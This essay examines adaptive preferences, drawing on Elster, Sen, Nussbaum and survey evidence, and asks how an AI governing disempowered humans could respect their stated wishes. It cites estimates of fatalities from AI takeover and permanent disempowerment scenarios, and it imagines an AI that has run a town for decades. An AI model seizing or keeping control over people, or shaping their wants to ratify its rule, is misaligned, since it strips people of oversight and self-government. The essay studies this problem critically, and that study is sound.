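# Adaptive preferences of disempowered humans and an AI's kindness on their own terms

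## What would it mean for an AI to be kind to humans on their own terms?

An adaptive preference is one that has formed or changed to fit what a person can get. Philosophers and economists who study poverty became interested in adaptive preferences because people with very little often say they have enough, and they still disagree about how far to take such people at their word. The same disagreement matters if an AI ever holds power over humans and is disposed to treat them well. The AI might give people exactly what they want, but their wants might have shrunk along with their power.

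Much of the writing on AI risk is about whether humans would survive after AI systems seized control or people handed it over. One argument for survival is that keeping humans alive would take few resources. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research estimated that sparing people would use well under one billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach, and would probably delay their industrial expansion by less than a month. Greenblatt thought it about 85% likely that the AIs would have at least some small motivation to spare people, either from their own values or through trade with other parties who cared. Greenblatt lowered the figure to about 70% to account for AIs that might be too hurried, locked in competition, or careless to do so. The overall estimate was still that about half of all living people would die, in expectation,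 partly because the takeover itself might be violent. Greenblatt called these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic.

The people who survived would still have lost control. Vladimir Nesov, in the essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, expects roughly this outcome if AI development continues on its present course. Humans would avoid extinction and live well on meagre resources, but they would never regain power. Nesov argues that a superintelligent AI could fix almost any other human misfortune with almost no resources, whereas giving humans real power would take matter and computing capacity on a scale that the AI would notice. So an AI would need only very slight regard for humans to make them comfortable, but much more to give them a say. One reader objected that this balance is fragile, since a little less regard would mean extinction and a little more would mean a real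 share of power. If Greenblatt's estimates are right, though, the range between those two is wide, running from less than a billionth of all resources up to whatever share would count as power.

### Christiano and Soares on helping the weak

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued for the likelihood of some such regard in 2023, in comments under *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, an essay by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Humans, Christiano wrote, care a little about other creatures even when those creatures are powerless. People who care about cows do not merely like having cow-shaped things around. They want the actual cows to get what the cows want, and they would try not to do anything that the cows would find crazy and perverse if they understood it. Christiano called this kindness, while admitting that the word was not a great fit, and measured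 it by the share of its resources that an agent would spend on helping weak agents get what they want. Humanity's share, on Christiano's guess, is well over a millionth. It would then be odd to feel confident that AI systems will have a million times less. (Christiano was no optimist about the larger picture, and put the chance that an AI takeover kills billions at around 50%.)

Kindness to people on their own terms is a narrower idea than general benevolence. The benefactor is the party with the power to help, whether a development agency, a government or an AI. It cares about whichever weak agents happen to exist and does not replace them with others it would like better. It helps them by their own standards, not by its own idea of what is good for them.

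Soares answered that the idea was underdefined. An AI might devote a trillionth of its resources to satisfying human preferences by granting wishes, in which case only the most careful people would end up alive and well. It might follow people's revealed preferences, shown in their choices, or their stated preferences. Or it might follow their extrapolated volition, which is what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Soares also asked whether an AI that satisfies preferences would let a baby grow up. On this view, most ways of being "kind" lead to outcomes people would not have chosen, and following their extrapolated volition is only one narrow possibility among many.

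The idea of extrapolated volition comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) illustrates it with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request but not help him. This case is easy because Fred would agree as soon as he looked inside. Yudkowsky warned people not to go much further when helping one another. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, he thought the helper should accept that, because people are bad at working out what others would want if they knew more, and too ready to meddle in other people's lives for those people's own good. He did not extend this rule to a wish-granting machine, which could kill Fred by obeying him. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel similarly distinguished between instructions, intentions,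 revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values as possible targets for an AI. He considered preferences an unreliable guide because they adapt to people's circumstances.

Christiano thought Soares made helping sound harder than it is. If ordinary people set out to help some creatures and the creatures really disliked the proposed help, the people would try something else. In practice, respecting someone's preferences usually includes respecting their autonomy and self-determination, which a helper can do without working out anyone's extrapolated volition. Christiano asked readers to picture a weaker species waiting for humans to arrive. One member hopes to be left in peace with a trillionth of the universe, while another is sure that the humans will remake their society in a way that is about as bad as murder. Christiano thought the second one misjudged how humans behave,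 since most people would ask first.

Soares had a different failure in mind, the one that matters most for adaptive preferences. The creatures in Soares's example never come to dislike the help. Their preferences are not very consistent, and they endorse each step but end up somewhere they would have rejected if they had been shown it at the start. Christiano replied that the dispute was instead about whether a helper would bring about an outcome that the creatures consider as bad as death. Christiano seems right on that narrower point, because people who are about to lose everything tend to object when asked. But a helper that relies on objections to detect mistakes will miss a gradual change that people endorse at every step.

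Soares also doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He guessed that humans, given the chance to fulfil the desires of a young alien species, would sooner teach the aliens the meaning of friendship. Another commenter saw no great danger in this, since a helper who is afraid of spoiling the aliens can leave them alone and give them neither power nor wisdom. But a benefactor that follows this cautious advice toward people who have already lost their power leaves them without it. Oliver Habryka expected an agent to lose this kind of kindness once it reflected hard on its values, because it would find no reason to favour the beings that happen to exist over better ones that could. Christiano took that as a claim about how humans would change if they thought for a long time, and did not believe it.

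Yudkowsky and Soares came back to the question in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Under the heading *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* they suppose, for the sake of argument, that an AI picks up a preference for "free people getting what they want" and spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe on it. Their top guess is that the hope is an illusion. The AI's other preferences would distort this one, and even undistorted it leaves a great deal open:

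- The AI grants any wish within a small budget, without safeguards, and humanity ends the first time someone wishes for that.
- It keeps people apart so that they cannot kill one another, grants them limited wishes, and all but the most cautious ruin their minds or their lives.
- It builds a small world and fulfils every apparent preference in it, spite and vengeance included.
- It governs by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, however much those values come to chafe.
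- It lets humanity grow and change, but tilts the growth toward its own odd preferences.
- It counts nearly all life forms equally as people and makes a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.
- It moves human minds into a simulation and leaves them to it, and whoever masters the simulation first rules there permanently.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as examples, not predictions. The list shows that "getting what they want" can be read in several ways, but not that an AI would read it badly. Christiano's reply also answers a fair part of the list, since people whose neighbours were acting out their vengeance would presumably complain to an AI that was willing to listen. The reply is weakest against the example of an AI that steers how people grow, because those people might like what they had become by the time anyone asked them.

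### Comfort without influence

People could lose their power without any AI seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that human influence could gradually decline as AI systems replace people as workers, officials, artists and companions, with each replacement making sense to whoever makes it. On this account, economies, cultures and states have served human interests tolerably well largely because they needed human labour and cooperation, and they would lose that reason to serve people once they could run without them. The paper calls people disempowered when they can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes, and it distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment.

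Relative disempowerment means that people's share of influence shrinks, which can happen even as they get richer. They might live well on state payments or returns on capital while AI systems make more and more of the economy's decisions. Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment in culture to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways livelier than ever but who remain marginal within the surrounding states. In government, relative disempowerment could look like success, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Elections would continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to tell them what to legislate and even what the law is. A state that no longer needed its citizens' taxes or cooperation would also have less reason to listen to them.

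Absolute disempowerment means having too little to meet basic needs. AI systems might outbid people for land and energy until necessities became unaffordable, even in an economy that was nominally very wealthy. In politics, it threatens basic freedom, because people would live under laws they cannot follow without a machine's help and a state that treats human input as a source of error. People in that position would have many reasons to complain. Relative disempowerment is harder for a benefactor to judge, because people living under it may not feel that anything is wrong.

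Kulveit and colleagues call a society's systems aligned to the degree that those systems satisfy what humans want. The difficulty with this measure is that a society can improve on it either because its institutions deliver more or because its people want less. Kulveit and colleagues recognize part of this problem in a footnote, where they remark that culture shapes preferences as well as reflecting them, and that the modern Western idea of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier peoples. They hold that one can still analyse how cultural patterns affect human welfare, but the footnote doesn't name a standard of welfare for doing so.

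Sahoo (2026) goes further in *Memetic Capture*, arguing that people notice when they cannot find work or their votes stop counting, but experience a loss of influence over culture as a change in what they want. Public consultations, boycotts and elections may miss this loss because they rely on people noticing it. Sahoo reasons from what culture does and has not measured such a loss, and people do sometimes turn against the culture that formed them. Still, the argument applies to Christiano's helper, who consults the beneficiaries and changes tactics if they object. After a long period of relative disempowerment, the people the AI consults would have formed their wants while they had less influence over culture.

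### A town that does not want its council back

Suppose an AI has run a town for forty years. The town council gave it control of the accounts first, then roads and planning, then schools, until the councillors had nothing left to decide and stopped meeting. The residents live comfortably, with reliable buses, little crime, and a home and a doctor for everyone. The AI has threatened nobody, and we can assume for now that it hasn't tried to influence what people think of it. It could restore the council within a month, but when it asks the residents whether they would like that, nine in ten say no. Hardly anyone under fifty-eight has ever voted in a council election.

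Nothing has obviously gone wrong. People often hand over decisions to doctors and accountants as well as to machines, and many of those who remember the old council may remember it as slow and quarrelsome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how decisions to delegate can each be reasonable, yet together weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and revise objectives. It uses the word "permanent" only for cases in which people have also lost every realistic means of getting their influence back. The town has not reached that point, at least on paper, since the AI is offering to reopen the council, but it is unclear whether the residents could still run one.

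The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), distinguishes incapacitation, in which people lose the capacity to build a flourishing life, from disenfranchisement, in which they lose their influence over the decisions that shape their society. Bales is writing about all of humanity, but his terms also describe more exactly what the town's residents lack. They have friends, projects and enough to eat, so they are not incapacitated. They are disenfranchised, because nothing that happens in the town depends on what they decide together.

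Bales's remaining category is domination, which is illegitimate power over someone. Here the residents' contentment may not count for much. For the political philosopher Philip Pettit, people are unfree whenever someone has the power to interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that power is never used. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) applies this to AI, arguing that even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent governor dominates citizens who cannot effectively contest its decisions. The town's AI would reopen the council if the residents asked, but they could not make it do so if it were unwilling. On Pettit's view, then, the residents are unfree however well the AI treats them. But most of them might not accept that view, and an AI that restored the council because of it would be putting a philosopher's account of freedom ahead of the residents' stated wishes.

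The AI can defer to the nine in ten and leave the council closed. Deference means acting on what people now say or show they want, without correcting it. Christiano's helper would do this after asking and hearing no objection. Or the AI can reopen the council anyway, because it judges that governing themselves would be good for the residents. This is paternalism, which means overriding or bypassing a person's choice for that person's own good. Soares's remark about teaching aliens the meaning of friendship illustrates how easily a helper drifts into paternalism.

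If the AI defers to the residents, it treats them as adults who have lived under the arrangement and can say whether it suits them. But it can then justify keeping power by citing an answer that forty years of its own rule may have produced, so it is unclear whether deference honours the residents or merely ratifies their loss. The AI could instead try to correct for those forty years, say by asking what the residents would want if they had kept their council all along. It would then have to decide which of their present attitudes are effects of the loss and which are their own, and it is far from clear that a benefactor can do this without relying on its own standard of a good life.

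## How do preferences shrink to fit what people can get?

To decide which of the residents' attitudes are effects of their loss, the AI would first need an account of how losing something, or never having it, changes what people want. Most later writing on the subject starts from accounts by the social theorist Jon Elster in *Sour grapes* (1982), the economist Amartya Sen in *The Standard of Living* (1985), and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum in *Women and Human Development* (2000). All three argued against welfarism, which judges policy only by how far it satisfies people's preferences or how content it leaves them. They agree that welfarism goes wrong when people's wants have shrunk, but disagree about what the shrinking consists of. In the town, that disagreement makes a large difference to whose answers the AI should worry about.

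### Elster's fox

In the fable, a hungry fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. A utilitarian, who wants policy to produce as much satisfaction as possible, would see no loss in keeping the grapes from him, since he does not want them. But the fox does not want them because he believes he cannot have them, Elster pointed out, and so his indifference is a poor reason for giving them to someone else. (La Fontaine's version of the fable, which Elster put at the head of a chapter in his later book, also called *Sour grapes*, ends by asking whether the fox didn't do better than complain.)

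Elster called this process adaptive preference formation. Wanting many things they cannot have puts people under strain, which they relieve by coming to think less of those things. The psychologist Leon Festinger had described a similar drive to reduce cognitive dissonance. People don't decide to give up the want, and they may not notice that it has gone. Elster thought the process tends to overshoot, so that people end up wanting less than they could get. His account is procedural, meaning that he judges a preference by how it formed and not by what is wanted.

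Several other processes can also bring wants into line with possibilities. Elster separated five of them from adaptation:

- Learning. A farm labourer who moves to the city and comes to prefer it may have found out what city life is like, or may just have got used to it. Elster's rough way of telling is to imagine sending him back. If he learned something he will go on preferring the city, and if he adapted he will come round to the countryside again. The sign is imperfect, because addictions are hard to reverse too.
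- Precommitment. Some people deliberately cut off their own options, as couples do who marry so that neither can leave on a whim. Their preference causes the restriction, whereas in adaptation the restriction causes the preference.
- Manipulation. Rulers benefit when their subjects are content with little, and someone might set out to make them so. Elster thought this was rarely the explanation. Subjects lower their own wants because constant frustration would be intolerable to them.
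- Character planning. Stoics and Buddhists set out to want less, and do it on purpose. They usually try to think better of what they have, while people who adapt think worse of what they lack. A man in a middling marriage can cultivate his wife's good points, or he can dwell on the faults of the women who turned him down.
- Wishful thinking. This changes what people believe about their situation, not how they value it. Someone who misses a promotion may decide that her superiors fear her ability, which is wishful thinking, or that the top job was never worth having, which is sour grapes.

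Suppose a retired councillor in the town says she does not want the council back. She may have seen the AI mend the roads faster than the council ever did, which would be learning. She may have decided at sixty to stop fretting about politics and take up gardening, which would be character planning. She may believe, wrongly, that the AI changes its plans whenever she writes to it. Or she may have missed the meetings badly for some years, then missed them less, and now remember them as a waste of evenings. Only the last case is sour grapes, but she would give the same answer to the AI's question in all of them. Elster accepted that in general one can tell adaptation from character planning only by looking at how the want formed, and that direct evidence of this is usually missing.

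### Freedom to do otherwise

Elster did propose some indirect tests, which came from a puzzle about freedom. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin had observed that if freedom meant being able to do what one wants, people could become freer by giving up desires, and a ruler could free his subjects by conditioning them to want less. Elster replied that a free person is free to do everything he *autonomously* wants to do. He admitted that he could not define an autonomous want, but he thought he could rule out adaptation in some cases. If a person wants to do x, and is free to do x and free not to, necessity cannot have shaped the want. The person must also know this, since someone who wrongly believes that the door is locked will adapt to staying in.

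Elster also drew a weaker inference, that people who want many things they can't get are probably not just fitting their wants to the available options. So in the town, the residents whose wants look least adapted are the one in ten who still want a council after forty years without one.

The nine in ten who say no also seem to pass the test, because the AI's offer apparently leaves them free to have a council or go without. But passing doesn't establish that necessity didn't shape their wish to leave it closed. No resident can have a council alone, and anyone who changed her mind tomorrow would still be outvoted. And if the residents could no longer run a council, they would be only formally free to have one. Elster mentions both problems, the gap between individual and collective freedom and the gap between formal freedom and real ability, but sets them aside.

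Timing is also a problem. The residents' wants formed over decades in which the AI made the decisions, and a want can outlast the necessity that produced it. Elster expected adapted preferences to respond when people's options change, with some people adapting to the new options and others ceasing to adapt and starting to want things they still cannot have. But he did not say how long either takes, and a survey in the week after the AI's offer might find only the old habit. Elster also acknowledged that a want that passes the test could have some other disreputable origin.

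Elster also tentatively proposed a test based on how a person ranks all options, available or not, as the set of available options changes. Her preferences pass if she never strictly prefers x to y when one set is available and y to x when another is. They can still pass if she becomes indifferent between things she can no longer have, because she no longer needs to compare them closely, or if she starts to draw finer distinctions among things that have come within reach.

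Elster illustrated this with a concentration camp. A free man prefers being free to being a prisoner, and being a prisoner to being a guard. Once inside, he comes to rank being a guard first, being free second and being a prisoner last. He has reversed his old preferences, and his first choice is now one of the two options left to him. The retired councillor has also reversed her ranking if she once preferred the council to the AI and now prefers the AI. But she would have done the same if she had simply learned that the AI governs better, so the AI could use this condition to find people worth asking about but not to settle their cases.

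### When contentment is the worse outcome

Elster's main example against utilitarianism is the Industrial Revolution in Britain. Suppose people in pre-industrial Britain, state x, were content and would have chosen to stay as they were. Industrialisation moves them to state y, where they are richer. They would not go back to x, but they now want a still richer state z, and lacking it frustrates them so much that their total satisfaction is lower than it was in x. A utilitarian who uses only preference rankings cannot say whether x or y is better, because people preferred x before industrialisation and prefer y after it. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction has to conclude that x was better.

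Elster rejected that conclusion. He argued that the smallest loss of satisfaction cannot always outweigh the largest gain in autonomy, and that people in y have gained autonomy because their wants no longer merely fit their circumstances. He suspected that something similar might explain a finding that American soldiers were more frustrated over promotion in the services where it was easier to get.

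If Elster is right, reopening the council could leave the residents more annoyed, and eager for powers that the council does not have, and still be an improvement. But his argument shows only that autonomy sometimes outweighs contentment, so the AI could not use it to work out how much discontent the residents should have to bear for the sake of more autonomous wants.

### Sen on people who never had the want

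Unlike the fox, who wanted the grapes before he gave them up, many of the people Sen writes about have lived with deprivation for so long that they may never have wanted what they lack. In his 1985 lectures, Sen described a person who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made satisfied with his lot. Sen did not think anyone could seriously believe that this person is doing well. In his view, happiness is part of what makes a life go well, but it does not make a life full of deprivation a good one.

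Satisfied desires are no better as a measure. Sen distinguished desiring a thing from valuing it, and argued that people at the bottom of a society often lack the courage to desire what others confidently desire, because they have no hope of getting it and fear disappointment. They may still value it, and might say so if they could reflect on it seriously and without fear. Sen wrote that the unemployed, the destitute and the "tamed housewife" may have "the courage to desire little", and that fulfilling those few desires is no great success.

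A few years later, Sen gave an address in Turin, published in *The New York Review of Books*, about people who had never had much reason to consider an alternative. Critics of his work on inequality between men and women had objected that rural Indian women typically did not envy men, see their position as a painful inequality or long for reform. Sen agreed that this was largely true, but argued that the women were less free than men whether they minded or not. He also knew of nothing in history to suggest that women would not value more freedom once they had experienced it. He said much the same about illiteracy. In the 1981 census only 41% of Indian adults, and 28% of women, could read, and people sometimes defended the neglect of elementary schools by saying that illiterate Indians were not acutely unhappy about being unable to read. Sen allowed that they might not be, but said they were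 still cut off from everything that depends on reading and writing.

He argues that the utilitarian calculus is biased against these people. Suppose a benefactor has one clinic to give. One village lost its clinic last year and complains loudly, while another has never had one and hardly mentions it. If the benefactor goes by the strength of people's desires, the clinic goes to the first village. The second will keep losing out to such villages for as long as its people expect nothing. Wherever help goes to those who complain most, those who have gone without for longest get the least. Sen made the point about a 1944 health survey near Calcutta, in which widows complained far less than widowers, though widows as a group were worse off. Nussbaum quotes him as saying that the utilitarian calculus "gives sanctity to that distortion".

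Sen treated desires as evidence of what people value, but evidence that is least reliable when a benefactor compares people who are badly off with people who are not. Observing people's choices would not solve the problem, because choices partly reflect desires, and people also choose things for reasons other than their own good, such as national pride or the benefit of a great-aunt. In the town, a single adaptation could lead residents to report high satisfaction, say they want no council and never turn up to planning meetings. The AI might then mistake these for three separate signs that all is well.

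### Functionings and capabilities

Sen's alternative was to look at what people can do and be with the things they have, rather than at their wealth. In one of his examples, the richer of two poor men eats more but is more undernourished, because he has a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease. His standard of living is therefore lower.

Sen used the term "functionings" for the things a person is or does, such as being well fed or taking part in politics. A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person takes it up. Someone who fasts and someone who starves may be equally hungry, but the one who fasts could eat. Some capabilities also require more resources in some societies than in others. Sen's example, taken from Adam Smith, is that the clothes and shoes a person needs to appear in public without shame depend on local custom.

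Adaptation became one of the main arguments for judging societies by capabilities instead of by satisfaction. If a woman gets used to being undernourished, a measure of her satisfaction will improve even though she is no better nourished. Nussbaum adds that even if someone could reliably adapt people to a very low standard of living, what they lacked would still matter.

Nussbaum saw some merit in welfarism because it comes from respect for people and a reluctance to impose anything alien on them. She placed her own view between welfarism and what she called platonism, the view that people's desires have no bearing on what is good for them. She thought governments should secure capabilities and let people decide whether to use them, and she listed the capabilities she considered most important.

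Ingrid Robeyns explains in *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* that adaptation also causes problems for the capability approach. If a community decides democratically which capabilities to count, people with low expectations may leave out the ones they think they could never have. A person may also have a capability but believe it is closed to her or not for someone like her. An observer who wants to respect her agency will then mistake her resignation for a free choice.

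This could easily happen in the town. If the AI's offer is sincere and the residents could run a council, they arguably have the capability to govern themselves and are choosing not to use it, just as the person who fasts chooses not to eat. A capability theorist would then have a good reason to leave them alone. But if they say no because they think only an AI can govern, the AI has not learned whether they would want to govern themselves if they saw it as a real option.

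### Vasanti and Jayamma

Two Indian women, Vasanti and Jayamma, are central to Nussbaum's account. Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who abused her. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot once she left her own family for her husband's home. She eventually left him, and later helped other battered women report their cases and pressed the police to act. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and gave them no chance of promotion. Her husband spent his earnings on himself, while she supported the children and did all the housework. She would not have put up with violence, but none of this struck her as wrong, and she treated her pay and her husband's spending as the way things were.

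Nussbaum says that women like these may have to go through two stages of awareness, first seeing that their situation is bad and then seeing themselves as citizens with a right to something better. Vasanti had already reached the first stage when she was living with her husband. Jayamma had reached neither about her work or her household. Nussbaum also talked with malnourished women in a desert village in Andhra Pradesh that had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme arrived, they apparently did not consider themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy. Afterwards they protested to the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. When Nussbaum asked what had changed most, they said they were cleaner now.

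Vasanti's case fits Elster's fable badly because she never stopped wanting the violence to end. She lacked the idea that her husband was wronging her and that she could demand better. Nussbaum hesitates over whether to call Vasanti's willingness to put up with abuse a "preference". An AI that looked only for desires people had given up would have overlooked Vasanti.

Nussbaum also counts wants that other people have deliberately instilled, which Elster classed as manipulation. She draws on John Stuart Mill's argument that men wanted women to obey them willingly, and used education to bring this about. Her account covers such cases because it looks at what people have come to accept, whoever or whatever brought them to accept it. (She also thinks Elster's account takes in too much, since people often do well to drop ambitions they cannot achieve.)

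### Whose answers are adapted?

If the retired councillor missed going to the meetings for years and then came to think they had been worthless, her answer is suspect on all three accounts. This assumes that governing oneself is among the basic goods that concern Sen and Nussbaum. A former colleague has compared twenty years of council budgets with forty years of the AI's and concluded that the AI's are better. Elster would not object to his preference, because it comes from something he learned. Sen and Nussbaum could still say that the town has lost something important, although his reasons would count in favour of respecting his wish to do without it.

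A thirty-year-old nurse has never voted in a council election or wanted to, and she finds the AI's question slightly odd. Elster's account could partly cover her, because he speaks of preferences *forming* under constraint as well as changing, and his pre-industrial villagers may never have wanted more than they had. But the process he describes starts with frustration, which the nurse has never felt. She is close to Sen's central case, someone who has had little reason to consider an alternative. In Nussbaum's terms, she has reached neither stage of awareness.

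Her neighbour is annoyed that the AI closed the swimming pool without asking anyone. He would like a say in such decisions, but he supposes that town life is like this and tells the AI not to bother with a council. Unlike the fox, he has not talked himself out of what he wants. Sen would suspect that he values a say but has no hope of getting one. His situation is roughly like Vasanti's during her marriage, although what he puts up with is far less serious.

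Since hardly anyone under fifty-eight has ever voted for the council, people like the nurse probably make up most of the town. Elster's account implies that the AI should worry mainly about the answers of older residents, who had something to give up. Sen's and Nussbaum's accounts imply that it should worry about nearly everyone's, but only if going without self-government is a deprivation like hunger, illiteracy or beatings. Many people would dispute that a comfortable town without a council is deprived, though few would dispute the other examples. The AI can apply Elster's account without settling that question, but the account gives it little help with the nurse.

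## How far do people really adapt to deprivation and lost power?

Elster argued from a fable and thought experiments, and Sen and Nussbaum mostly from particular people and places. Their examples do not establish how common adaptation is or how far it usually goes. If most people adapt almost completely, the AI should expect the town's residents to sound content whatever they have lost, and it can learn very little from their answers. If most adapt only partly, those who miss something important will usually keep saying so, and the nine in ten who turn down the council are more likely to mean it.

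How far people adapt seems to depend on what they have lost. Germans who fall into poverty stay dissatisfied, while people who become disabled often recover part of their former satisfaction. There is much less evidence about people who lose political power. Almost all of the evidence comes from surveys, and people can give a cheerful answer for several reasons.

### Three things behind one number

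Suppose the AI asks residents every year how satisfied they are, from 0 to 10, with their say in the town's affairs, and the retired councillor's answer has risen from 3 to 7. She may feel no better but be using the scale differently, if 10 used to mean voting on the budget and now means getting a prompt reply from the AI. Or she may feel better because she no longer broods about the meetings, but would still take her old seat back. Or she may have stopped wanting the seat. Only in this last case has her preference changed, since a preference is a ranking of one option above another.

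In Elster's mechanism, people become more content by giving up a want, as the fox does with the grapes it can't reach. But people also cheer up for other reasons, such as new friends or a garden, while still wanting what they lost. They can also stop wanting something and stay miserable.

The economists Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2014) warn in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data* that after a bad shock, people may gradually reinterpret the scale on which they rate their contentment. Their scores will then recover even if they feel as bad as before, and a researcher who sees only the scores will mistake this for adaptation.

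### Illness that people do not report

Sen's example of the widows who complained less than widowers comes from a survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out at Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap (2017), in *Morbidity in India since 1944*, count it as India's first public health survey, and Lal and Seal (1949) published the results as a book, *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*. The widows and widowers lived in the same area, so a difference in local clinics is unlikely to explain why the widows complained less.

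It is harder to say what does explain it. Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, discusses the common observation that a typical rural Indian woman, asked about her personal welfare, would find the question unintelligible or would answer by describing how her family was doing. Sen did not accept that she therefore has no welfare of her own. A widow who answers for her family has not become content with being ill or stopped wanting to be well. Another widow may feel ill but think it improper to complain to a stranger. The survey cannot distinguish either woman from a widow who has adapted, but it does support Sen's warning against helping only those who complain most.

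Sen later made a similar comparison between whole states in a 2002 editorial in the *British Medical Journal*. Kerala had the highest literacy and the longest life expectancy of any Indian state, but also by far the highest rate of reported illness. Bihar, which had poor schools and medical care, had one of the lowest rates of reported illness. People in the United States reported even more illness than people in Kerala, disease by disease. Anyone who took these reports at face value, Sen wrote, would have to conclude that Bihar was the healthiest of the three and the United States the least healthy.

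His explanation was that people with schooling and doctors recognize illness more easily, whereas people without them may take a treatable condition for a natural state. This is mostly a matter of what people know. A man in Bihar who thinks everyone his age coughs has not stopped wanting clear lungs. The wording of the surveys makes the problem worse. Srinivasan and colleagues recount that until about 1960, India's national surveys counted people as ill if they had been confined to bed for at least a day or could not carry on their normal activities. Later surveys counted any deviation from a state of physical or mental well-being, which left respondents to decide what well-being was. One member of a household could also answer for another.

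Part of the difference in reported illness between Kerala and Bihar may be real, too. One study of Kerala that Srinivasan and colleagues summarize found that the odds of reporting an ailment were more than four times as high for people over sixty as for younger adults. A state where people live longer will have more old people with chronic diseases.

*Are Self-Reports of Health and Morbidities in Developing Countries Misleading* (Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2009) found that poorer and less educated Indians reported more illness in three national surveys from 1995 to 2004. One might expect the opposite if deprivation keeps people from noticing illness. People with no schooling had about one and a half times the odds of reporting any illness that better educated people had. For sickness in the previous fifteen days, their odds were about two and a half times those of people who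 had studied beyond secondary school. Srinivasan and colleagues also found, in a national survey from 2014, that people of lower social and economic status reported more illness. However, the study of ailments in Kerala found that people in the highest spending group there were 41% more likely to report an illness than people in the lowest. Its author thought that better access to doctors could produce such differences artificially.

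These results count against the idea that poor people generally fail to notice that they are ill, but they do not show that poor people notice every illness. Suppose forty of a hundred unschooled villagers are ill and half of them realize it, while fifteen of a hundred graduates are ill and all of them realize it. The villagers will report more illness, twenty cases against fifteen, but a benefactor who relies on their reports will miss half of the sick villagers. To find out how much people miss, researchers would have to examine the same people they question. Srinivasan and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet established a reliable link between self-reports and clinical examinations.

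The Indian evidence is mainly a reason for caution about what the thirty-year-old nurse in the town says. She reports no lack of influence, much as someone in Bihar might report no illness, and the AI cannot tell from her answer whether nothing is wrong or she has never had reason to look.

### Falling into poverty

Researchers can study adaptation more directly by following the same people for years. Clark and colleagues did this with the German Socio-Economic Panel, a yearly survey, using about 438,000 answers from almost 54,000 people between 1985 and 2012. They counted people as poor if their household income, adjusted for household size, was below 60% of the national median. In each survey, respondents rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. The researchers compared each person's ratings only with that person's other ratings, so it did not matter if some people were habitually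 gloomier or always gave lower numbers.

Someone just below the poverty line rated life 0.14 points lower than when not poor, which is about as much as marriage raises the rating. At half the poverty-line income, the drop was 0.35 points, about as large as the drop after a separation. To see whether people adapted, Clark and colleagues took 8,115 cases in which a person became poor for the first time in the survey, and grouped the later ratings by how long the person had been poor. The gap between ratings before and during poverty stayed at roughly 0.2 to 0.3 points throughout. The one clear exception was a partial recovery among women who had been poor for five years or more, which came from those who were sixty or older when they became poor. Some of them may have been recovering from the death of a husband.

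Clark and colleagues checked whether this result was misleading. It did not change when they allowed for the depth of poverty, in case people had adapted while also getting poorer and the two effects had cancelled out. It also did not change when they dropped the shorter spells, in case the people who adapted best had left poverty soonest. Unemployment, which earlier research had found people do not get used to, did not explain the result either. Fewer than a tenth of the cases began with a job loss, and satisfaction recovered more in those cases than in the others, probably because many of the people found work while they were still poor.

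If the Germans in poverty had come to feel better, or had started to give higher numbers to the same feelings, their scores should have risen, and on the whole they did not. Either change could still have occurred if something else was getting worse at the same time, but the two effects would have had to cancel out almost exactly. The scores don't show whether people came to want less, because Clark and colleagues did not ask them what they hoped for, and someone who has given up on finding a better job may be just as dissatisfied as someone who is still applying.

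The people Sen worried about most are also missing from this part of the study. To measure how long someone had been poor, Clark and colleagues needed to see when the poverty began, so they left out anyone who was already poor when first surveyed. They also compared people with their own past, and a woman who has been content with very little all her life has no better-off past to compare with. They found that people whose fathers had less education did not react differently, but a father's schooling is a rough measure of a lifetime of low expectations. Their conclusion that the "happy slaves" of the philosophical debate are not so happy after all holds for people who became poor in a rich country, but it is much weaker evidence about a widow in Singur.

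But Di Tella, Haisken-De New and MacCulloch, using the same German survey, found that people adapt completely to changes in income within four years. Clark and colleagues reply that most of those changes were not falls into poverty, and many were increases. They found that when people's income fell but stayed above the poverty line, their satisfaction dropped about half as much as it did after a fall into poverty, and did not seem to recover.

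Tania Burchardt found a similar asymmetry in Britain. In *Are One Man's Rags Another Man's Riches?* (2005), she used up to ten years of the British Household Panel Survey to compare people who had the same current income but different income histories. Over the longer period, people seemed to get used to a rising income but much less to a falling one. Burchardt inferred people's expectations from how satisfied they were with their incomes. On this evidence, a person's aspiration level, the level of some good they treat as the mark of doing well, seems to rise more easily than it falls. But a survey of satisfaction with income cannot establish whether people's aspirations have changed or whether they have just started to use the word "satisfied" differently.

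If political influence works like income, the AI has some reason to be reassured about the older residents, because those who minded losing the council should still mind, and many should still say so. Di Tella and colleagues also found that people did not adapt to changes in the prestige of their occupation, and losing a council seat is perhaps more like losing prestige than like taking a pay cut. The AI can't take the same reassurance about residents who have never had any influence.

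### Becoming disabled

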